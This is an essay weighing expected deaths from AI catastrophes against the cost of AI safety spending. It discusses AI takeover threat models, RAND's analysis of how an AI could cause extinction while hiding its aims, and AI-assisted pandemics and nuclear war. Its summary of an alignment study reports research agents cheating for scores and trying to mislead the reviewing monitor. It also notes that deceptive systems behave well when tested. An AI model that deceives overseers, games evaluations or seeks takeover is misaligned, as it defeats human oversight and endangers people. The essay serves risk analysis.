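He has another objection to the argument that an AI would spare people because doing so would take few of its resources. The argument assumes an AI that calmly weighs what it would gain and lose, but present-day systems that defy people have often slipped into a deluded or malicious persona. A system in that state might kill people even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

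The point about resistance is a good argument against deaths from industrial expansion, although an AI system that already held all power could move people into shelters first. It is a weaker argument against deaths during the struggle for power, which make up much of Greenblatt's total. The airliner comparison seems weak because everyone on a plane goes through the same crash, while humanity is spread over every continent. Even the deadliest disasters in Steinhardt's historical record left most people alive. But no past disaster involved an enemy far more capable than people and able to hunt down survivors.

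Levin says his figures imply that about 89% of people die on average in a takeover. That follows if a takeover means one of the 37% of outcomes in which more than 1% of people die, and if the middle cases kill half of humanity on average:

(29% × 100% + 8% × 50%) ÷ 37% ≈ 89%

Greenblatt's 50% also covers takeovers in which hardly anyone dies, so the two averages are not directly comparable. A better comparison is the share of expected deaths that occur in scenarios with a substantial number of survivors, which is about half for Greenblatt and, on the same assumption about the middle cases, 12% for Levin.

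Even so, Levin's 8% chance of an outcome in the middle range looks small only next to his 29% chance of near-total extinction. If those middle outcomes kill half of humanity on average, they account for about 330 million expected deaths, four times the total in the running example. But his range starts at 82 million deaths, so some of those outcomes would kill far fewer than a billion people.

### A takeover that fails

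AI systems might kill many people in a takeover attempt that fails. Greenblatt's 50% figure covers only worlds where AI systems eventually take over, including any failed attempts that come first, so it leaves out deaths in worlds where humans keep control.

A weaker system might kill more people than a stronger one. A very powerful system could take control without much violence, while a weaker one might need a pandemic to disable its opponents, or might have to carry out threats to make governments back down. The more rogue systems there are, the more likely it is that at least one would gain from mass death. But a system that still needed human allies would have reason to kill fewer people.

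The deaths would stop when people shut the system down or contained the weapon it had released. Greenblatt gives no separate estimate of the toll, which could be anything from zero to billions. He notes that safety work that fails to prevent an eventual takeover could still save people from these earlier attempts. On the present-people view, that could be a large benefit, especially if a failed attempt led governments to act before a stronger system tried again.

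### What RAND found about killing everyone

The research organisation RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction using weapons and processes that people already understand. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change. They considered whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

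The RAND team found no plausible way for an AI system to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, the explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens might get closer to 100%, but something would still have to reach the communities that cut themselves off. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the team could not rule this out.

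Warming from ordinary carbon emissions would leave somewhere habitable, even if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and last for centuries. Vermeer says a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would make Earth too hot for anyone to live on. The team unexpectedly accepted this as a true extinction threat, though they were unsure what AI would contribute to it.

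For any of these plans to work, an AI system would have to aim to cause extinction and control the physical systems involved. It would also have to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after its human maintainers died. That last requirement could restrain a system that aimed to survive, because the power stations and data centres it ran on would probably shut down as people died.

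These obstacles apply mainly to killing the last survivors. A billion deaths would be about 12% of humanity, while extinction by the 2022 tournament's definition requires more than 99.9999%. A war can kill a large share of humanity without anyone aiming at extinction, and a terrorist doesn't need to pursue people on remote islands or keep a data centre running afterwards. RAND's conclusion that extinction would be very hard is therefore compatible with a serious risk of billions of deaths.

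RAND's study is less reassuring about an AI takeover. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI system with lasting control could kill survivors over centuries, or force some people to kill others. That seems right, and it means that remoteness protects people only while no hostile system is in control. The RAND team also recognised that an attacker could combine methods, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

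Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because people care about its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He still supports spending on AI safety research, and he thinks even people who don't believe AI could cause extinction have reason to support it, because the same precautions would reduce smaller and more certain harms.

### A pandemic engineered with AI's help

Several of the obstacles that RAND found would not apply to a human attacker. AI might help design a pathogen, while people supplied the motive, did the laboratory work and released it. The attack would not depend on AI systems surviving the collapse that followed.

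Direct deaths equal the population multiplied by the share infected and by the share of infected people who die. A disease that infected 40% of humanity and killed 30% of those infected would kill about a billion people. One that infected 80% and killed 60% would kill about 4 billion. With rates like these, which are invented, a disease could cause a partial catastrophe while being far less than 99.99% lethal.

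In a pandemic, some people would recover and others would never catch the disease. *Extinction of the human species* explains that to cause extinction, a catastrophe has to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where people live, or leave the survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. It also has to overcome people's efforts to stop it, and quarantine and vaccines could limit the deaths well before that point. If hospitals, food deliveries and power supplies broke down, many people would die without ever being infected, so Levin's warning about sudden failure applies here too. But a virus can't deliberately search for survivors, so an outcome in the middle, where many people die but some survive, is much more likely after a pandemic than after a takeover by a hostile superintelligence.

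### A nuclear war that AI helps to start

AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if it has no goals of its own. RAND considered scenarios in which governments give AI a role in launch decisions, false messages or sensor data convince leaders they must strike, or AI systems gain unauthorized access to weapons through weak safeguards. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* adds that rapid progress in AI could make rival powers see the future as all-or-nothing, which would raise the stakes of any conflict between them.

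The death toll of a nuclear war would depend mainly on famine. In CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the abstract of a lecture at Stanford University, the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon estimates that explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, roughly ten times as many as fallout. He estimates that environmental damage and the breakdown of society could kill about ten times as many as the explosions, mostly by destroying agriculture. He says scientists can calculate blast deaths fairly easily but find famine deaths hard to predict.

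A 2022 study by Xia and colleagues in *Nature Food* estimated how many people would die of famine after a nuclear war. In the most extreme war between the United States and Russia that it modelled, about 5.34 billion people could starve, according to SDP Noticias' *El devastador número de muertes que provocaría una guerra nuclear mundial*, a Spanish-language news report. That would leave nearly 3 billion people alive if famine were the only cause of death.

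The famine would follow from nuclear winter. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world. Scientists broadly agree that a large amount of soot at that height would cool the planet substantially, but they disagree about how much would get there. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes a split between researchers at universities and civilian agencies, who mostly expect severe cooling, and those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, who mostly doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories' interest in a credible first strike has affected their judgement. He may be right, but how high the smoke would rise would still be uncertain.

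The US Congress requested an independent review, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). It found large uncertainties at each step, including how much material in a modern city would burn, whether separate fires would merge into firestorms, and how much soot rain would wash out. It also found that many older studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than countries now have. Its own proposed scenarios use 2,000, 400, 150 and 1. But the review did no modelling and didn't link any scenario to a death toll, so it neither confirms nor refutes Xia's figure. A United Nations panel expects to report in 2027.

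A nuclear war might kill hundreds of millions of people, short of a partial catastrophe, if the sceptics are right about soot, but it could kill several billion if Toon is right. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that a limited exchange could disrupt food, water and power far from the explosions, so famine could follow even without much cooling. Adaptation could lower the death toll. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes research on foods that could replace lost harvests. Survivors would mostly be people who lived away from the targets and could still get enough to eat.

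### If the middle is nearly empty

If Levin is right that a takeover would usually kill either very few people or nearly everyone, the case for preventing takeover hardly changes for someone who thinks extinction is possible, because the present-people view still counts all the deaths in an extinction. For someone who rejects extinction as far-fetched but accepts that AI could kill billions, the case for safety work rests mostly on the risks of people misusing AI to make weapons and of wars that AI helps cause.

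That argument is weaker, but it could still be enough to justify government spending. If an eighth of the 80 million expected deaths in the running example came from disasters with survivors, and safety work cut those deaths by 1%, it would save 100,000 expected lives. At a total cost of $10 billion, that is $100,000 per life. A government that values each life at $4 million would get back 40 times what it spent, though a donor would still save more lives per dollar by giving to the health charity.

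AI safety work would prevent these deaths only if it reduced the dangers that cause them. Research that keeps AI systems from seizing power might do little to stop a person from releasing a dangerous virus, or two governments from starting a nuclear war because of a faulty warning system. Pandemics and nuclear wars can also happen without AI, so safety work should be credited only with preventing the deaths that AI would have added. It also has to be compared with vaccines, disease surveillance and arms control as a way to prevent them.

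## How much safety work lowers the risk

In the running example, a $10 billion programme cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1%. That 1% is the least certain number in the calculation. Thousands of people have estimated how likely an AI catastrophe is, but very few have estimated how much a given amount of safety work would change that likelihood.

Nobody can observe a catastrophe that safety work prevented. Researchers can test bed nets by handing them out in some villages before others and comparing malaria deaths. But AI safety work protects a single world, which in the example has a 98% chance of avoiding catastrophe anyway. Researchers would need to watch about 15 million similar worlds, half with the programme and half without, to tell a 2% risk from a 1.98% risk by counting catastrophes. Instead, they have to rely on assumptions, forecasts and tests on much smaller problems.

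### The published assumptions

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) considered how much a century of spending on the world's health systems would reduce the risk of extinction from disease. 80,000 Hours estimated some years ago how much an extra $100 million a year could reduce the risk from AI. The 0.01% Fund is a proposed fund that would aim to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points for every $100 million to $1 billion spent. The table converts these figures, and those of Shulman and Thornley, into the cost of reducing risk by one percentage point.

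| Source | Danger | Cost | Assumed cut in risk | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% Fund | Any existential catastrophe | $100 million to $1 billion | 0.01 points | $10 billion to $100 billion |
| 80,000 Hours | AI | $3 billion ($100 million a year for 30 years) | 0.1 points (1% of a 10% risk) | $30 billion |
| Running example | AI | $10 billion | 0.02 points (1% of a 2% risk) | $500 billion |
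| Shulman and Thornley, preferred figure | Nuclear war, pandemics and AI | $400 billion | 0.5 points | $800 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious figure | Nuclear war, pandemics and AI | $400 billion | 0.1 points | $4 trillion |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Extinction from disease | $250 billion | 0.03 points (1% of a 3% risk) | $8.3 trillion |

The highest cost is more than 800 times the lowest. At $10 billion per percentage point, the programme in the running example would halve the 2% risk, but at $8.3 trillion it would cut the risk by only 0.06% in relative terms. For a government that values every life in the world at $4 million, the programme would then be worth its cost only if the chance of 4 billion deaths were at least 0.1%, instead of 0.006%.

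Some of these figures are targets or assumptions, not estimates. The 0.01% Fund's price is a target, and nobody has shown that enough projects exist at that price. The World Bank had estimated that bringing all human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would prevent at least 20% of pandemics, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed the same 20% reduction in deaths from bioterrorism and biological warfare. They assumed only a 1% reduction in extinction risk, because anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design the pathogen to defeat medical defences. They knew of no quantitative assessment of how far existing US health security spending, almost $13 billion in 2017, had lowered the chance of any kind of outbreak.

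The $8.3 trillion figure depends on Toby Ord's 3% estimate of the existential risk from engineered pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates of the extinction risk are lower, at 2% a century or much less, which would make each point more expensive. But the cost per point falls if the aim is to prevent billions of deaths and not only extinction, partly because ordinary health systems would probably do more against a pathogen not designed to kill everyone. Metaculus forecasts imply a 7.6% chance that an engineered pathogen kills a tenth of humanity this century. If better health systems cut that risk by 5%, a number invented for illustration, the $250 billion would remove 0.38 percentage points, at about $660 billion per point.

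Shulman and Thornley do offer their figures as estimates. They list a set of measures against all three dangers that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they expect these to lower the chance of a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. To support this, they ask readers to imagine a huge set of possible worlds that match everything we know about ours but differ where we are uncertain. They claim the measures would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds, and they call this "a low bar". Their preferred estimate is five in 1,000.

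The required reduction looks larger as a share of the total risk. They put that risk at about 1.85% per decade, so a cut of 0.1 points removes about 5% of it, and a cut of 0.5 points removes more than a quarter. A $400 billion programme might well achieve that, but the thought experiment is no evidence that it would, because a sceptic can imagine fewer worlds in which the measures work.

Their total is also a poor guide to AI safety in particular, because about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion they itemise would pay for pandemic defences and at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. If that $10 billion produced a fifth of the 0.1-point reduction in risk, it would match the running example.

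The 80,000 Hours figure is the only estimate in the table that is specifically about AI, and it is old and rough. The 30 years of spending is an added assumption, and it isn't clear whether the 1% was relative or absolute. If 80,000 Hours meant a full percentage point, the cost would be $3 billion per point, a tenth of the figure in the table.

### What forecasters expect safeguards to achieve

The best evidence about safeguards is a set of forecasts about a much smaller disaster. For a 2025 paper, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that, in 2028, people would cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots.)

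The median expert put that chance at 0.3%. When the institute asked the experts to assume that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median rose to 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when safeguards were added to the same scenario. Under these safeguards, AI companies would keep their most capable models private and block attempts to trick the models into giving dangerous help, and major economies would require sellers of synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and orders.

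On these medians, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk a year and the safeguards remove 0.85, or nearly 90% of what AI added. That cuts the total risk of 1.25% a year by about two-thirds, which makes the 1% in the running example look very cautious. But the experts were told to assume that governments and companies had adopted the safeguards, and getting every major economy to pass such a law might be the hardest part. The forecasts also don't include a cost.

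The epidemic in the question also has to kill only 100,000 people, while a partial catastrophe kills at least a billion, or 10,000 times as many. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite research on past chemical and biological terrorism, which found that attacks with ten times as many deaths were about a third as likely. If human-caused epidemics followed the same pattern up to a billion deaths, the safeguards would reduce the risk of one that large by about a hundredth as much, or 0.0085 points a year. Over a decade this would be 0.085 points, about four times what the running example assumes.

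That calculation extends the pattern far beyond any attack on record. The safeguards might also be least effective against the most dangerous attackers. A government weapons programme could employ experts and make its own DNA, so it would rely less on chatbots or commercial suppliers.

The safeguards could save many lives even if nobody ever caused a partial catastrophe. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk from attackers who act alone, assuming that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and also helps attackers plan. The annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Safeguards that removed all the added risk for 25 years would save 300,000 expected lives, compared with 800,000 for the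 programme in the running example.

All of these forecasts could be badly wrong. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compared predictions with the results of a randomised trial. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. Some had only the internet, and the others also had AI models from summer 2025. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference could be due to chance. Virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate predictions, at 30% for the internet group and 40% for the AI group.

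The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after Parry and colleagues told them the results. Before they heard the results, the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Experts had earlier underestimated how soon AI would do well on written tests. Most of those in the 2025 study thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The later group overestimated how much that kind of knowledge would help a beginner in a laboratory. If AI adds less danger than experts think, safeguards on AI can reduce the risk by less. The trial can't show how much newer models would help.

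### Whether alignment research fixes known faults

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers can measure whether it corrects faults in present models, and it often does. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of this research. They chose ten faults, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions).

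For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small model. They tested each idea for about half an hour on one chip, compared scores and repeated the process for up to two days. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. But the improvements were far from complete. In two runs on sycophancy, the full set-up closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one.

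The agents also outscored the best ideas from 28 human safety researchers on all seven faults the humans worked on. The comparison favored the agents, because each human had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its score.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on a behavioural test of all ten faults. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

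These results show that alignment research can change how models behave at fairly low cost. How much it lowers the chance that billions of people die is much harder to estimate. A method that removes a quarter of measured deception would remove a quarter of the danger from deception only if the dangerous cases were typical of the ones that tests catch, and they probably aren't. A system that deceived people to gain power would have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test.

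Chen and colleagues recognise a similar limit. Their agents can work only on faults that somebody has built a test for, and some faults may be too new or too rare to have one. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks, which commercial models usually go through. Converting results like these into percentage points of catastrophe risk requires a large guess.

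### Which deaths each kind of work prevents

A single percentage for "safety work" also combines activities that would save different people from different disasters.

| Work | Deaths it could prevent | Deaths it would mostly miss |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse safeguards | Attacks by people who need AI's help | Attacks by governments with their own experts |
| Alignment | AI takeovers, including failed attempts | Attacks by people using an obedient system |
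| Pandemic defences | Pandemics from any source | Nuclear war, and takeovers that don't rely on disease |
| Food resilience | Famine after a nuclear war or another loss of harvests | Deaths from explosions, disease or a hostile AI system |
| Refuges | Deaths of the few people inside | Nearly everyone else's |

Safeguards against misuse depend on alignment, because training a system to refuse a terrorist's requests does little good if the system has dangerous aims of its own.

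Pandemic defences include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and monitoring of wastewater for unfamiliar genetic material. They work whether the pathogen came from an AI-assisted attack, a laboratory accident or nature. Smaller pandemics happen often enough for governments to learn which defences work, so the effect of spending on them is easier to estimate than the effect of spending on alignment research.

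Food resilience reduces the number of people who would starve after a nuclear war but doesn't change the chance of one. If 5.34 billion people would otherwise starve, as in the worst war that Xia and colleagues modelled, cutting famine deaths by 1% would save 53 million people. Shulman is more hopeful than some researchers that emergency measures would reduce mass starvation, but he and Thornley expect a war between the United States and Russia to kill billions.

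A refuge would do almost nothing for people alive today. If a disaster killed 4 billion people, a refuge might keep 10,000 alive, while cutting the death toll by 1% would save 40 million. The refuge's main purpose would be to let humanity recover, which is why Shulman and Thornley class refuges among the goods that mostly benefit future generations. The 0.01% Fund's price is based partly on measures like refuges, so it is probably too low for someone who counts only present people.

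The combined effect of different measures can be less than the sum of their separate effects. If safeguards prevented half of all attacks and vaccines halved the deaths from the rest, deaths would fall by 75%, not 100%, because the vaccines would have fewer deaths left to prevent.

### Current spending and diminishing returns

The effect of another $10 billion also depends on how much people have already spent. There seems to be no reliable total for AI safety spending. Much of the work happens inside AI companies, where the same research can make a model both safer and a better product. The public sums are fairly small. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in grants for AI safety research from the US National Science Foundation in 2023. Their proposal of up to $10 billion over a decade could mean spending $1 billion a year, 50 times as much.

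Early money usually goes to the most promising projects, so later money achieves less. In a simple model, each doubling of total spending lowers the risk by the same amount. An extra $10 billion then amounts to about 3.5 doublings if the world has spent $1 billion so far, one doubling if it has spent $10 billion, and only a seventh of a doubling if it has spent $100 billion. The same programme could therefore lower the risk 25 times as much after $1 billion of spending as after $100 billion.

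Returns might not fall so smoothly. In a young field, early researchers may spend years working out which problems to study, which would help later researchers. AI agents could also make research much cheaper. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for each agent, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers. But people still have to decide what to test and whether to trust the results, and extra money may not speed that up much.

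Safety research also needs computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models whether a leading AI company should free up more of it for safety research by serving its customers less or by doing less research into more capable AI, which would delay that AI. The paper reports that, according to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending went on something other than serving paying customers. On those figures, taking the extra computing power from capability research is the better option in the model, although different assumptions about the losses from delay can reverse this result. A company that did this would also slow AI down, so it would be hard to separate the effect of the safety research from the effect of the delay.

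### Work that makes the danger worse

Safety work could raise the risk, for example by speeding up AI progress. Chen and colleagues built agents that try to raise a score, and a company could use similar agents to raise capability scores. The team warns that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because researchers can get quick feedback on capability, while some serious alignment faults may appear only after a system has been working for days. Safer models are also easier to sell, which gives companies more money to build the next ones. This matters less if the companies would have made the same progress a few months later anyway.

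Good test results could also make people too confident. If a model passes every known test, a company may release it sooner or give it more control, even if the tests missed a dangerous fault. Agents that do safety research may also produce misleading results. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by such agents. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its plans. None of the 39 became a reported result. However, the count includes only the cheating that monitoring caught, and the researchers expect that an agent more intent on a high score could tamper with the scoring or manipulate the tests.

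Fixing one fault can also worsen another. Chen and colleagues cite research in which training a model to behave consistently reinforced bad tendencies it already had. In the trial on Opus 4.8, they therefore had the agent work on all ten faults together and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. That guards against worsening any of the ten, but not against other side effects.

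Suppose a programme has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 2% and a 40% chance of raising it by 2%. On average it cuts the risk by only 0.4%, less than half the figure in the running example. If the chances were reversed, the programme would not be worth having even if it were free. Arguing that any risk above some low value justifies the spending doesn't help here, because a harmful programme does more damage when the danger is larger. A funder can reduce this problem by choosing projects that are unlikely to backfire. Checking orders for synthetic DNA, for example, seems unlikely to speed up AI.

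### Lowering the risk for a limited time

Safety work done now may lower the risk for only a few years or decades. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that longtermists often overlook this. He discusses Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by one-millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom reasoned that Earth could support 10^16 lives over the next billion years, so a 1 in 100 million chance of saving them all is worth 100 million lives.

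That works only if people who survive this century also survive the ten million centuries after it:

chance of surviving N centuries = (1 − risk per century)^N

For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting ten million centuries, the risk would have to fall to about one or two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk between 15% and 20%. A seemingly tiny cut in total risk therefore requires an enormous cut in the risk in each century, including centuries that nobody alive now can influence.

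Thorstad applies the point to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who assume that spending $250 billion would lower biological risk in every future century. He recalculates their results assuming that the spending lowers that risk only in this century, and that humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction from all causes in each century. Under one of their estimates of biological risk, the cost of saving a year of life rises from $18–$50 to $35,000–$100,000.

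A reader of Thorstad's blog series on the paper replied that the danger may be temporary. If humanity faced ten centuries with a 10% risk in each, and then almost none, a small cut in this century's risk would still save a great many future lives in expectation. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall that far.

Someone who counts only people alive today can largely ignore this dispute. Nearly all of those people will have died within a century, so the risk in the year 3000 doesn't affect them. The running example doesn't assume that safety work lowers the risk permanently.

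Other disasters could still cut short the lives that safety work saves, but this reduces the benefit only slightly. If a person would otherwise live 40 more years and faces a 20% risk per century of dying in some other catastrophe, that risk lowers the expected gain from saving them by about 4%.

The value of safety work depends heavily on whether it prevents a catastrophe or only postpones it. Someone who would die in an AI takeover in 2040, but would otherwise live until 2080, gains 40 years if the work prevents the takeover and five if it delays it until 2045. A forecast that stops at 2050 would count a catastrophe delayed until 2051 as prevented. People alive today get the full benefit only if the protection lasts for decades. If that requires repeating the $10 billion programme every few years, each life saved costs several times as much.

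## Whether government cost-benefit tests support the spending

Governments routinely decide whether a small cut in the risk of death is worth its price, such as when they set air pollution limits. In the United States, a few billion dollars of AI safety spending passes a cost-benefit test under most published assumptions, even if a catastrophe would leave survivors. One well-known economic model appears to support spending several per cent of national income, but the case for spending that much is much weaker.

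### How governments value a life

Shulman and Thornley write that economists find the value of a statistical life by estimating how much people in a representative group would pay to cut their risk of death this year by a small amount, often 1 in 10,000. If they would pay an average of $1,420 for a 1-in-10,000 reduction, the value of a statistical life is $14.2 million.

Some economists ask people what they would pay to lower their risk of death. Others look at behavior, such as how much people spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets, or the extra pay workers get for servicing nuclear reactors. European agencies tend to use surveys, while American agencies rely mainly on wages. Both methods have weaknesses. People answering a survey don't have to pay the amount they name, and workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are.

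The $14.2 million is the current figure from the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department raises it as prices and real incomes grow. Leigh points out in his Australian Treasury lecture that the figure isn't a market price for any one person's life.

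Officials also discount future benefits, counting a benefit for less the later it comes. At 7% a year, a life valued at $7 million counts for $3.6 million if the death would happen in ten years, which is close to the $4 million in the running example. Using $14.2 million and a 3% rate gives $10.6 million. At that value, a US government that counted only Americans would fund the $10 billion programme if the chance of 4 billion deaths were at least 0.06%, instead of 0.16%. If the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, the chance would have to be at least 0.3%, instead of 0.8%.

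The discount rate changes with the administration. In 2023 the Biden administration revised Circular A-4, the main guidance for analysing regulations. According to the National Law Review, the revision dropped the 7% rate and set a default of 2% for effects up to 2079. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the White House budget office withdrew the revision in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version. Safety research is a spending programme, not a regulation, but the guidance for federal programmes was also reversed. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) replaced a 2023 version with one from 1992.

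In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a monetary value on lives saved by its rules on fine particles and ozone, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The agency's reason, according to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), was that its old approach conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. Carrier Management (2026) reports that W. Kip Viscusi, a law professor who helped develop the government's method of valuing lives, said abandoning such estimates would undermine the rationale for all health and safety regulation.

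If officials held AI forecasts to the agency's new standard, they would assign no monetary value to the benefits of safety work, because forecasts of mass death from AI are far less certain than estimates of deaths from air pollution. But leaving a benefit out of the calculation counts it as zero, which is usually a worse estimate than an uncertain number.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

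Shulman and Thornley apply the standard method to their $400 billion package of measures, with their cautious figure of a 0.1-point cut in the chance of an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They expect the world's population to stay below 9 billion until 2035, so if everyone faces the same risk, such an event would kill at least five-ninths of Americans. The rest is multiplication:

cut in each American's risk = 0.1 points × 5/9 ≈ 0.055 points

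expected American lives saved = 0.055% × 330 million = 181,500

value of those lives = 181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

value after ten years' discounting at 7% = $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

That makes the benefit-cost ratio about 1.6. The package also passes the test on the present-people view, because Americans already alive would get about 80% of the years of life saved, a share worth about $517 billion.

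Most of these inputs make the package look worse than Shulman and Thornley think it is. They round the cost up from about $320 billion. They assume the government pays everything at the start and all the benefit comes at the end. The $7 million is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, when its main figure was $11.8 million. They also leave out the benefit of preventing disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people. With the inputs they consider more reasonable, the ratio rises above 20.

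| Version | Cut in risk | Value of a life | Discount rate | Benefit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.1 points | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| Cautious, with the current value of a life | 0.1 points | $14.2 million | 7% | $1.31 trillion | 3.3 |
| Preferred | 0.5 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 |
| Cautious, if only 1 billion people die | 0.1 points | $7 million | 7% | $129 billion | 0.3 |
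| Preferred, if only 1 billion people die | 0.5 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $1.61 trillion | 4 |

The last two rows apply the calculation to one billion deaths, the smallest event that counts here as a partial catastrophe. That would be a ninth of humanity instead of five-ninths, so the benefit is a fifth as large. The package then fails the cost-benefit test with the cautious inputs and passes with the preferred ones. Most of the difference between the two sets comes from the larger cut in risk assumed in the preferred set, which is the input with the least evidence behind it.

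Medical spending often has to meet a stricter standard. US analysts commonly cite a limit of $50,000 for each year of healthy life gained. Shulman and Thornley object that this limit dates from the mid-1990s and hasn't been updated for inflation or rising incomes, which would raise it above $100,000. At $100,000 a year, the cautious version is worth about $412 billion and barely passes. At $50,000, the whole package would fail, although they believe many of its separate measures would still pass.

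### The part that pays for AI safety

Shulman and Thornley make a separate argument for the pandemic defences, which take most of the money. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad comes about once a century, cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures would cost. This argument is strong because it is based on a disaster that has already happened. There has been no comparable AI disaster, so whether the AI portion, at most $10 billion, passes a cost-benefit test depends on forecasts of AI risk.

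On the cautious inputs, it doesn't need to achieve much:

cut in risk needed = $10 billion ÷ $646 billion × 0.1 points ≈ 0.0015 points

The $10 billion therefore passes if it has about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill 5 billion people. The running example assumes that the same money cuts the risk by 0.02 percentage points, 13 times the reduction needed to pass. Even at the highest published price, $8.3 trillion per percentage point, $10 billion would cut the risk by 0.0012 points, only slightly less than needed.

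If the catastrophe would kill 1 billion people, the spending would have to reduce its probability by 0.0077 percentage points, just under 1% of the 0.88% chance that superforecasters gave for 2050. The running example's 1% relative cut is therefore barely enough for this smaller death toll when the government counts only Americans and uses the lowest value of a life and the highest discount rate.

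Toby Ord made several objections to the method in comments under an earlier version of Shulman and Thornley's chapter. He argued that a package with a benefit-cost ratio only a little above 1 probably includes some measures that pass easily and others that fail, and that the government should pay only for those that pass. The same applies to each additional amount spent on a single measure. Thornley agreed that this was important, but he thought each measure would plausibly pass on more realistic assumptions. He added a paragraph saying so, and the 2025 version of the chapter includes the ratio above 20.

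For AI the objection works mainly against large budgets, because later money probably achieves less than early money.

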